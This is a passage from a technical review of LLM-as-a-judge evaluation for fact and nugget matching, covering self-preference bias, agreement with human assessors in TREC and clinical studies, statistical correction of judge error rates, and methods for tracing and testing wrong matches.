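Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether models favor their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight models favored their own answers, with or without a list of grading criteria. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias.

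This measures disagreement with other judges about whole answers, and no doctor checked which ranking was right. A model probably writes and judges answers by the same priorities, such as how many caveats to include, so it will often prefer its own. A fixed list of reference facts prevents the judge from applying most of those priorities.

Judges can still favor their own answers when they grade against yes/no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this bias using criteria that an answer had failed. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly marks such criteria as met in its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 8% of those in the unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

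The researchers used two benchmarks on which a program can verify every criterion. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the differences were small and uncertain. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a test that code must pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio is based on few errors. When the researchers sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty, the ratio remained above 7 in three of them.

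The code result may be weak evidence about fact matching. A model that writes faulty code has presumably missed the fault, and may miss it again when judging the code. In fact matching, the judge only checks whether a statement is in the text, which is no harder for the model that wrote the text.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is somewhat closer to fact matching because some of its criteria require particular information. Six of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, five had ratios below 1 and one was at 1.00. The bias raised the score GPT-5 gave its own answers by about four points out of 100, and the score Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave its own by nearly eleven. Judges showed less self-preference on criteria about accuracy than on those about communication. These figures are less certain than those for the other two benchmarks because the correct labels were the majority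 verdict of five models.

On IFEval, self-preference was slightly stronger when judges checked one criterion per call than when they checked all of them in a single prompt, so a staged pipeline offers no obvious protection against it. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly.

Good references seem to reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers with every type of reference, but a correct human-written reference narrowed the difference. Lin found no self-preference when judges graded against official answers. Each judge family's average scores for the two model families' answers differed by at most 1.2% of full marks. However, Lin tested only two families on 24 questions and could have missed a small bias.

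If a system under comparison comes from the same model family as the judge, the simplest precaution is to choose a judge from another family. If every major family is in the comparison, the evaluator can use a panel of judges from several families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. The evaluator should also report each judge's scores separately, so that readers can easily spot a system that ranks first only with its own family's judge.

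## Agreement with human assessors, and the effect of errors on scores

In the 2024 TREC evaluation, Pradeep and colleagues compared GPT-4o's matches with those of professional assessors at NIST. The competing systems answered 301 questions from Bing search logs, using passages from a large web collection. NIST had the resources to judge 45 runs (a run is a system's full set of answers) on 56 questions, about 35,000 decisions on whether an answer conveys a nugget.

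For each of 36 questions, GPT-4o drafted 30 nuggets, and the assessors then added, removed or combined nuggets, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 questions, the assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. The assessor who prepared a question's nuggets then matched them to every answer without seeing the model's labels. Pradeep and colleagues replaced some or all of these human steps with GPT-4o and compared the results.

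| Who prepared the nuggets | Who matched them | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then assessors | Assessors | 36 |
| Assessors | Assessors | 20 |
| GPT-4o, then assessors | GPT-4o | 36 |
| Assessors | GPT-4o | 20 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 301 |

In the last condition, a model also decided which passages were relevant enough to supply nuggets. The main score is the strict score for vital nuggets, which gives no credit for partial support and is averaged over all of a run's questions.

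### Ranking systems and grading single answers

On the 36 questions with edited nuggets, fully automatic scoring ranked the 45 runs in almost the same order as the assessors did. Kendall's tau was 0.887 for the vital score and 0.901 for the score over all nuggets. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.887 means that automatic scoring and the assessors ordered about 56 of the 990 pairs of runs differently.

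Agreement was much weaker within a single question. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 answers to each question separately and averaged the results, tau was 0.490 for the vital score, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. Keeping the edited nuggets and automating only the matching raised tau to 0.662, which means about one pair in six was in the wrong order. A good part of the disagreement in the fully automatic condition therefore came from the nuggets rather than the matching.

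Averaging explains most of the difference between the two levels. A question had about nine vital nuggets, so one changed label moves an answer's score by about 0.12 but moves the run's average over 36 questions by only about 0.003. Errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it mostly cancel out in the average, but they can easily change which of two answers to the same question scores higher. Pradeep and colleagues therefore recommend the automatic scores for comparing systems and call them inadequate for debugging individual answers.

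The ranking agreed less well with the assessors on the 20 questions whose nuggets they wrote themselves (tau of 0.727). Having fewer questions accounts for some of the drop, since tau also fell to 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's drafts may account for the rest, because an assessor who edits a draft will probably keep some of its wording and emphasis. If so, the 0.887 partly reflects the model's influence on the human scores.

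### Fewer full matches and more partial ones

The comparison of labels on identical nuggets isolates the matching step. Each cell gives the percentage of labels.

| Nuggets and matcher | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, assessors | 35.6 | 6.6 | 57.9 |
| Edited, GPT-4o | 27.2 | 18.7 | 54.1 |
| Written by assessors, assessors | 33.6 | 3.5 | 62.9 |
| Written by assessors, GPT-4o | 24.6 | 17.6 | 57.8 |

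GPT-4o chose partial support far more often than the assessors did, and chose both full support and no support less often. Pradeep and colleagues conclude from the lower rate of full support that GPT-4o was stricter, but this depends on how partial support is scored. The strict score gives it no credit, so on the edited nuggets the score would fall from about 0.36 with the assessors' labels to 0.27 with GPT-4o's. With half credit, the scores would be 0.39 and 0.37, and with full credit, GPT-4o's labels would give the higher score (0.46 against 0.42).

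At least some of the partial labels look like mistakes. GPT-4o judged that one answer only partially supported the nugget that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The answer, printed in full in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), states that the rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe" for supplying slaves, which most readers would probably call full support.

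The study compared one assessor with one model on each question, so it can't establish how many of the differences are errors. Two careful assessors would also have disagreed on some nuggets, but nobody measured how many. The assessor had prepared the nuggets and knew what each one was meant to include, while GPT-4o had only the wording. A second assessor working from the wording alone might have differed from the first in much the same way. Pradeep and colleagues point out this gap and add that another model or prompt might behave differently.

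On the edited nuggets, GPT-4o and the assessor both chose full support for 23.8% of the answer-nugget pairs. If partial support counts as no match, a rough estimate from the published figures is that the two agreed on 85% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.65.

### The opposite result in 2025

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with longer questions of two or three sentences and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Assessors edited the nuggets, then the assessors and GPT-4.1 each matched them to the answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives strict vital scores for 20 runs on 22 questions.

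| Run | Assessors | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

All 20 runs scored higher with GPT-4.1 than with the assessors. The cause isn't clear, because the model, the questions and the year's assessments all changed. But model judges are evidently not always stricter than human assessors, so an evaluator can't reuse a correction such as "add eight points" from one year to the next.

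The rankings still agreed fairly well. In the published scores, which have two decimals, tau is about 0.83, and 14 of the 190 pairs of runs are in the opposite order, including the top two.

Upadhyay and colleagues also counted how many parts of each question an answer covered, counting a part as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. All 20 runs also scored higher on this measure with GPT-4.1. A single false match is enough to cover a part, so the measure is especially sensitive to lenient judging.

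The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another track from that year, on writing reports. Assessors checked 24,399 sentences from short reports against the nuggets, while a Llama 3 70B model scored the longer reports, which could run to 10,000 characters. The organizers report the two sets of averages separately, which is sensible because a difference between them could come from either the matcher or the report length.

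### How often physicians agree

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) used several human raters per fact, which can supply what the TREC comparison lacked. Physicians chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment. Two AI systems each wrote a discharge summary for every patient. Seven physicians then judged whether each summary contained each fact, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The language-model judge was a "jury" of ten models that also decided by majority.

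| Compared with the physicians' majority | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model jury, summaries by the GPT-4o system | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Model jury, summaries by the DeepSeek-R1 system | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| One physician, summaries by the GPT-4o system | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.83 |

The last row gives the average agreement between each physician and the majority of the other six. Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the jury is no worse than a single physician, within a tolerance of 0.10 in kappa. The result for the GPT-4o system supports this. For the DeepSeek-R1 system, the difference was 0.02 in the jury's favor, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.15. The lower end of this interval is outside the tolerance, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value below 0.001.

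The comparison is also between a jury of ten models and one person. Each model alone agreed with the physicians' majority substantially less than the jury did, so the result doesn't apply to an evaluator who uses one model as the judge. Three models voting together passed the same test at a lower cost. All of these kappas are uncertain because there were only 90 facts per system.

The physicians did not always agree with each other (kappa 0.67), even though they were answering a yes/no question about facts that colleagues had selected for their importance. Some facts had more than one part, so raters could disagree about partial matches. One such fact was that the patient left with medication to prevent blood clots and with anemia at a hemoglobin of 9 g/dL.

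*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) tested a harder version of the task. Two clinicians read 300 sentences from patients' notes and decided whether the physician's summary stated each one directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. The two clinicians' kappa with each other, weighted so that adjacent labels count as partial agreement, was 0.65. GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other. The model differed from both clinicians more than they differed from each other, so ordinary disagreement between assessors can't fully explain the gap. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and it takes a lot of judgment to apply the middle label, which covers sentences that support a statement in the summary but add details to it.

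Assessors seem to agree more often on smaller facts. In *VeriFact: Verifying Facts in LLM-Generated Clinical Text with Electronic Health Records* (2025), a clinical study unrelated to Liu and colleagues' pipeline of the same name, three clinicians checked each of 13,290 statements against patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences in text written by a model, and on 73.3% and 66.6% respectively in text written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to matching, because the clinicians were checking for support in a long record.

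The kappa of about 0.65 between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors is close to the kappa between two clinicians. Kappas from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a value in this range doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o is a bad judge.

### How errors change a coverage score

Two error rates determine how a judge's mistakes affect coverage recall. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of covered facts that the judge marks as covered. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uncovered facts that it wrongly marks as covered. If p is the true coverage, then a fraction p of the facts are covered and the judge accepts TPR of them, while 1 − p are uncovered and the judge accepts FPR of those:

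measured coverage = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.30, and an answer covers 40 of 100 reference facts. The judge accepts about 37 of the 40 covered facts and 18 of the 60 uncovered ones, so the expected score is 0.548. An answer that covers 60 facts has an expected score of 0.672. The judge's errors reduce the difference between the two answers from 0.20 to 0.124.

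The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, a straight line with slope TPR − FPR. This slope, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts covered and uncovered facts equally often. The judge's errors therefore multiply every true difference between scores by J.

The table shows the formula's results for this lenient judge and a strict one. The strict judge has a TPR of 0.67 and an FPR of 0.05. These are approximately GPT-4o's rates on the edited TREC nuggets if a nugget counts as a true match only when the assessor marked it as fully supported.

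| True coverage | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.424 | 0.174 |
| 0.40 | 0.548 | 0.298 |
| 0.60 | 0.672 | 0.422 |
| 0.80 | 0.796 | 0.546 |

Both judges have a J of 0.62, so each step of 0.20 becomes 0.124 in both judges' scores, although those scores are 0.25 apart. Both judges also keep the order of the systems.

Whether the measured score is too high or too low depends on the true coverage, p, as well as on the judge. The score is correct only when p = FPR/(1 − TPR + FPR), which is 0.79 for the lenient judge and about 0.13 for the strict one. It is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it.

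When true coverage is low, false positives can make up much of the score. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries and had GPT-OSS 120B look for them in summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-OSS found 2,607, a coverage recall of 7.8%. If it had a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of only 0.05, true coverage would be about 3%, and more than half of the matches would be false.

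The reference list affected this score even more than such errors would. Llama worked only from the earlier hospital notes, and the judge found support in them for only 18.8% of the physicians' facts. Llama's summaries covered 33% of the supported facts. Many of the unsupported facts may have been decisions that the physician made at discharge, and leaving those out would not be a failure to summarize.

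### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true coverage:

p = (measured coverage − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the lenient judge, a measured score of 0.548 gives a corrected score of (0.548 − 0.30)/0.62, or 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

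The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from a sample of facts that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[c(1 − c)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁]/(TPR − FPR)²

where c is the measured coverage, n the number of facts the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of uncovered and covered facts in the labeled sample. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged cases and 200 labeled ones, the 95% intervals based on this formula contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did, except at a few values.

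Suppose people label 100 covered and 100 uncovered facts for the lenient judge. Even if the judge scores an unlimited number of facts, the corrected score of 0.40 has a 95% margin of about ±0.09. Most of this margin comes from uncertainty about the FPR, so labeling more uncovered facts would narrow it somewhat. The real margin would probably be wider, because the formula treats facts as independent, but several facts often come from the same answer.

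Averaging the same 200 human labels over a random sample of the facts, without any judge, would give a margin of about ±0.07. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than this. A judge that is equally accurate on covered and uncovered facts must be more than 85% accurate, and just above that level it does better only when true coverage is near one half. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

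For a single system, a mediocre judge may add nothing to the human labels needed to correct its errors. Correction is more worthwhile when one labeled sample can be used for many systems, but this requires the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by J magnifies errors in the measured score when J is small. If J is 0.10, an error of 0.02 in the measured score becomes an error of 0.20 in the corrected one. The correction can also give impossible values, such as a negative coverage when the measured score is 0.25 and the estimated FPR is 0.30.

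The correction can also fail if the covered or uncovered facts in the labeled sample are easier or harder to judge than those being scored. An uncovered fact is easy to reject if the answer never touches on it, but much harder if the answer discusses a relative with the same name, as with the Bergman fact. A labeled sample with few such near misses will make the FPR look too low. The sample can have a different share of covered facts without causing this problem, because TPR and FPR are calculated separately for covered and uncovered facts.

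The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rate differs between the systems being compared. For example, the judge may wrongly accept many facts that match only in topic from a system that writes long answers full of related material, but fewer from a system that writes short, specific answers.

| | True coverage | TPR | FPR | Measured | Corrected with A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
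| System A | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.548 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.27 |

B is better, but A leads by 0.08 in the raw scores and by 0.13 after the correction. Judging more answers would make this wrong result look more certain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but when Mistral Large was the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

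Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. A method called PPI++ did better. It takes the average human label for a system's answers and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average score on the unlabeled answers and its average score on the labeled ones. The adjustment gets little weight if the judge is poor. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval still missed the true value.

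The judges were better at grading math answers, and their J did not differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. These judges were deciding whether answers were correct, which can require solving the problem. Matching facts is usually easier, so J should often be higher for that task.

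The 2025 TREC scores suggest that error rates also differ between systems when the task is matching facts. The assessors gave genSubQ_merge and wingii-v3-gpt almost the same score, 0.22 and 0.21, but GPT-4.1 gave them 0.25 and 0.32. With only 22 questions, chance could explain part of this difference, but the overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Equal error rates would shrink the gap between good and bad systems, yet the average gap between the assessors' top two and bottom two runs was 0.31 in the assessors' scores and 0.36 in GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 seems to have scored the stronger systems more leniently.

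An evaluator comparing two systems with similar scores should therefore have people label facts from both systems' answers. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates and J, with their intervals, and the difference in J between the systems. Fiedler also recommends drawing a weaker conclusion if J is low or the difference is large.

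## Why a wrong match is hard to trace, and how to trace it

Suppose a judge compares the four film-director facts with a longer answer that has been split into twelve facts. One entry in its reply pairs R4 with G3 and gives the verdict "full". R4 is the reference fact that Jean-Luc Godard revolutionized European cinema with *À bout de souffle*. A person looks up the sentence G3 came from and finds it describes how a younger director, Vincenzo Caputo, borrowed from Godard. The match is wrong, and at least six errors could have produced it.

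| Possible cause | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| Bad extraction | The sentence ended with "his style changed European cinema", meaning Caputo's style, and the extraction step replaced "his" with "Godard's" |
| Right passage not found | Another fact, G9, conveys R4, but the judge settled for the first fact that contained Godard's name |
| Wrong entailment judgment | The judge took Caputo's borrowing as proof that Godard revolutionized European cinema |
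| Misread rule for partial matches | The judge counted influence on one director as part of R4 and wrote "full" where the rule requires "partial" |
| Misplaced label | The judge's reasoning ended in "none", but it wrote "full" in the verdict field |
| Self-mapping | The judge matched R4 to itself, then added G3 because the format required a G identifier |

All six produce the same entry but need different repairs. A pronoun that the extraction step got wrong has to be fixed in that step, and a wrong verdict has to be fixed in the judge. In the second case the coverage score is still correct, because G9 conveys R4.

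A staged pipeline records the results of its intermediate steps, which let Ardestani and colleagues attribute errors to the filters or to the entailment check. A holistic prompt leaves only its input and reply to examine. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways evaluation with language models can fail. One is "black-box labeling", where a single label is hard to interpret because it stands for a complicated judgment.

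Even with separate steps, a later step can't always fix an earlier step's mistake. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), on fact-checking, notes that a verifier can keep, demote or rescue a passage but can't insert one that extraction never selected. The person who called the match wrong may also be mistaken. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists ambiguous annotation as a cause of apparent errors, along with bad decomposition, insufficient evidence and faulty verifier reasoning.

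### What a written reason can show

Asking the judge for its reasons sometimes exposes the cause of a wrong match. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a model with 9 billion parameters check 293 claims against stored evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The evidence included a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. A program that compared verdicts with the marked passages then changed the verdict to "not enough information". Someone who saw only that final label would probably have blamed the search for evidence or the judge's reading of it, though both had worked.

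The researchers examined 33 claims that ended as "not enough information" even though the judge had a complete set of the annotated evidence and the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The judge had abstained on 15 of them, and the checking program had overturned its verdict on the other 18. In five of the 18, the verdict field contradicted the reasoning, as in the Labor Day case. The program also made mistakes, such as when the word "states" in a claim about revenue going to states in Nigeria triggered a rule meant for claims about what someone had said. The software that processes the judge's replies is therefore another possible source of a wrong match.

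In a separate test, ten judges from eight model families received the same evidence. Eight of the judges gave a total of 27 verdicts that each contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. In 19 of these cases, those passages pointed to the correct label. A program could therefore use the rest of the reply to correct many such verdicts, but it would sometimes replace one wrong verdict with another.

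A reason that agrees with its verdict is harder to interpret, because it may not describe what produced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judge models choose between pairs of answers with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 for one answer and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On 100 pairs of factual answers, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the answer with the newer date, but the dates appeared in none of its written reasons. The dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons, yet its choices still moved by 32 points.

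These are older models, and they chose between whole answers. A matching prompt wouldn't normally contain such labels, but it has other features that could influence a verdict without appearing in the reason, such as a fact's position in the list or how famous a director is.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the term "rationalization bias" for giving plausible but unfaithful reasons. They tested a three-step remedy on judges that compare summaries. The judge first writes notes with quoted passages, then scores each summary from those notes without changing them, and finally ranks the summaries by score. Tapwal et al. report that this made judges much less sensitive to misleading labels. For fact matching, an evaluator could collect quotations in one call and decide the match in a second call that contains only those quotations and the reference fact.

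This limits what can influence the verdict, but the judge may still ignore its own notes. In *Cherry-pick Override*, on most of the claims where the judges wrongly chose one side, they had just written down the evidence for the other.

### Tracing the error step by step

Tracing a wrong match requires the exact prompt, the raw reply and the model version. The version matters because providers replace their models, and a rerun on a newer model tests a different judge. Dietz and colleagues list this problem as "LLM evolution".

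The evaluator should first repeat the original prompt several times to see how often the error recurs. Even with sampling switched off and the random seed fixed, 20 verdicts changed when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests. On another set, of 714 claims, two consecutive runs gave identical replies, so the evaluator has to measure stability each time. If the wrong match appears in only half of the runs with the original prompt, its absence from one run with a changed prompt is weak evidence that the change fixed it.

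The next checks go from cheap to expensive.

| Check and result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier comes from the answer's list | Open self-mapping | All six causes, including self-mapping with a G identifier added |
| The quotation occurs in G3 and in the original answer | An invented quotation | A change of meaning during extraction, and every error in judging or labeling |
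| The judge accepts the pair when it is alone | The other facts as a necessary cause | Bad extraction, a wrong entailment judgment or a misread rule |
| The judge rejects the pair when it is alone | A consistent misjudgment of the pair | Interference from other facts, self-mapping or a misplaced label |
| The match survives when the facts change order | A fixed position in the list as the cause | A misjudged pair, or confusion with similar facts |
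| The match disappears when the facts change order | An error that occurs in every order | An effect of order, or ordinary variation |
| Several people independently reject the match | A mistake by one annotator | Which step failed |

The program that looks for quotations needs to tolerate small differences, or it can mistake genuine quotations for invented ones. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether model-written texts violated professional codes of ethics and quote the offending words. A strict search found only 62.3% of the 1,343 quotations in the texts. Most of the others were there, but the judge had left out formatting symbols or had shortened or reordered the words. Allowing for these changes raised the figure to 93.7%. The other 85 quotations were missing altogether.

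The judge can quote G3 correctly even if G3 is inaccurate, for example because the extraction step wrongly replaced "his" with "Godard's". To check G3, the evaluator has to compare it with the original sentence and the text around it.

Running the pair alone removes eleven answer facts and three reference facts from the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how the rest of the prompt affects a judge's ability to find errors in a text. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall, the share of errors it found, by 2 to 5 percentage points. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. These results suggest cutting unrelated facts from the isolated pair's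 prompt but keeping the original passage around G3.

Testing a pair in isolation changes several things at once, including the prompt's length, the number of similar facts and the number of verdicts the judge writes. If the judge rejects the isolated pair, the evaluator can restore the other facts in stages to see when the error returns. Isolation can also make a correct match look wrong if it takes both G3 and another fact to support R4.

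Another test is to replace the reference fact. Anichkov and colleagues ran an equivalent test on 300 texts that their judge had found to violate a rule. When they substituted a rule from another profession's code, the judge returned "not violated" for 91.3% of the texts. When they substituted another rule from the original code, it did so for 68.7%.

If the verdict doesn't change when a rule is replaced, the new rule may also apply, the judge may be ignoring the rule, or it may be relying on something else in the prompt. In a hand check of 30 texts for each kind of substitution, the new rule applied to nine texts when it came from the same code and to none when it came from another profession's code.

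For the Godard match, the evaluator could replace R4 with a statement about penicillin. If the judge still accepted G3, it would not be using the reference fact. Replacing R4 with a different statement about Godard is a harder test, because a judge that matches on names alone would probably still accept G3.

Shuffled facts need new identifiers, and the evaluator should compare the results with those from the same number of runs on unchanged input. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two versions of their system, which gave the judge the same evidence for 99 of 100 claims but in a different order for 31. Accuracy was 65% with one version and 61% with the other. The change in order may not have caused this difference, because an identical rerun also changed whether three of the 100 verdicts were correct.

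The human annotators shouldn't know the judge's verdict. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve a model's decision instead of examining it. The annotators should work from the original answer and the written matching rule, and the evaluator should keep each annotator's labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that criteria often allow more than one reasonable rating, which a single "gold" label hides. In *TenetBench*, three specialists agreed unanimously in only 75% of cases on whether a text violated a rule. If annotators disagree about the Godard match, the rule for partial matches may need rewriting, and changing the judge may not help.

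Suppose these checks give these results for the Godard match. G3 has the same meaning as the original sentence, and the quotation is genuine. The judge repeats the error in nine of ten runs of the unchanged full prompt but rejects the pair in all ten runs when given the pair alone. It accepts the match in eight of ten shuffled prompts, always citing the fact about Caputo. Three people independently reject the match.

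These results rule out bad extraction and an invented quotation. They also make it unlikely that the cause is a fixed position, a disputed label or a consistent misreading of the pair. The remaining plausible explanations are self-mapping, confusion among similar facts, and a verdict field that the judge fills in wrongly when it writes a long reply.

The evaluator could next run R4 alone against all twelve answer facts, so that the judge writes only one verdict. If the error persists, neither the other reference facts nor a long reply is needed to produce it, and the evaluator can remove the answer facts a few at a time. If the error disappears, the evaluator can restore the other reference facts one by one.

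### Planting errors in a correct answer

Tracing a match this way is slow, and it begins only after someone notices the error. An evaluator can instead damage a correct answer by a known amount and check whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues did this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can We Trust the Judges?") with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia.

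For each question, a language model paraphrased the correct answer to make version A0. A program identified facts in A0 that didn't overlap with the question, and a model ranked them by importance. The researchers divided about the top 80% of these facts into four groups. A model altered one more group at each level from A1 to A4, which produced 500 answers in total.

In the example about American independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A2 also changes the year to 1781. A3 turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event, and A4 has the colonies leaving Spanish rather than British rule.

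A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so its correlation with the damage level should be close to −1.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| General judge prompt, range for six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| General judge prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Ragas factual correctness, GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims split by Llama 3.3 70B, then checked by an entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |
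| Claims split by Gemma 3 12B, then checked by an entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |

The Ragas metric tracked the damage better than any of the general judge prompts. This may be partly because it used a different model, but the two Llama rows suggest that the method matters too. Llama did worse when it scored the whole answer than when it only split the text into claims for a small entailment model to check.

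The test favors metrics that count claims, because the researchers made each version worse by altering more facts. The average Ragas score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts left unaltered. A general judge might reasonably give A1 a very low score if its one error was serious, leaving little room to score A4 lower. Scoring this way would weaken the judge's correlation, but it wouldn't be a mistake.

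The damage levels are also imperfect. In a blind comparison of 80 altered answers with versions by a human expert, two evaluators had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of cases. This supports the procedure, but their individual choices agreed little more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.113). Some alterations also missed the main point of an answer. The judge models were open and mostly small, so current models may do better.

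Individual verdicts can be wrong even when the score falls as expected. Dietz and colleagues include "ignored label correlation" in their list and recommend measuring agreement between judges and people on individual labels. For fact matching, an evaluator could start with an answer that conveys every reference fact and alter one fact at a time. Only that fact's verdict should change. If the verdict on Fellini also changes when the evaluator alters the sentence about Godard, the judge isn't judging each fact separately.

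### Testing the wording of a fact in advance

Some wrong matches come from a badly worded reference fact, which a person can correct before scoring begins. In Dietz's annotation tool, an expert looks through the systems' answers in random order, without system names, and highlights useful passages or writes notes. A model then rewrites this material in a standard form, but the expert decides what counts as important. For a report on avocado farming in Mexico, one note about crime became a question about how rising demand had contributed to criminal activity.

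The tool's preview shows how many answers contain the nugget, quotes them, and grades each from 1, for only mentioning the topic, to 5, for covering the nugget completely. One answer got a 4 for a passage that linked criminal groups to avocado production. If the expert has already highlighted a matching passage, the preview also shows whether the judge finds it. If the judge misses it, the expert can change the nugget's wording immediately.

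After scoring, the expert can see how a single nugget affects the ranking of systems. This helps find suspicious results, such as a good answer that scored low because of one badly worded nugget. The expert can also put false or unwanted information in an "avoid" category, which lowers the score of any answer that contains it. A contradiction then has its own entry, so it can be distinguished from an omission.

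The design keeps people from approving a model's proposals without thinking, because they identify the important information before the model suggests any wording. But the preview uses the same matching prompt as the final scoring, so it repeats the judge's mistakes. An expert can recognize a false match from its quotation, but won't notice a missed match in an answer they haven't read closely. The expert might also fit the wording to one judge and a few sample answers, which could make it work less well with others. Dietz presents the tool as a prototype and doesn't measure whether it reduces wrong matches.
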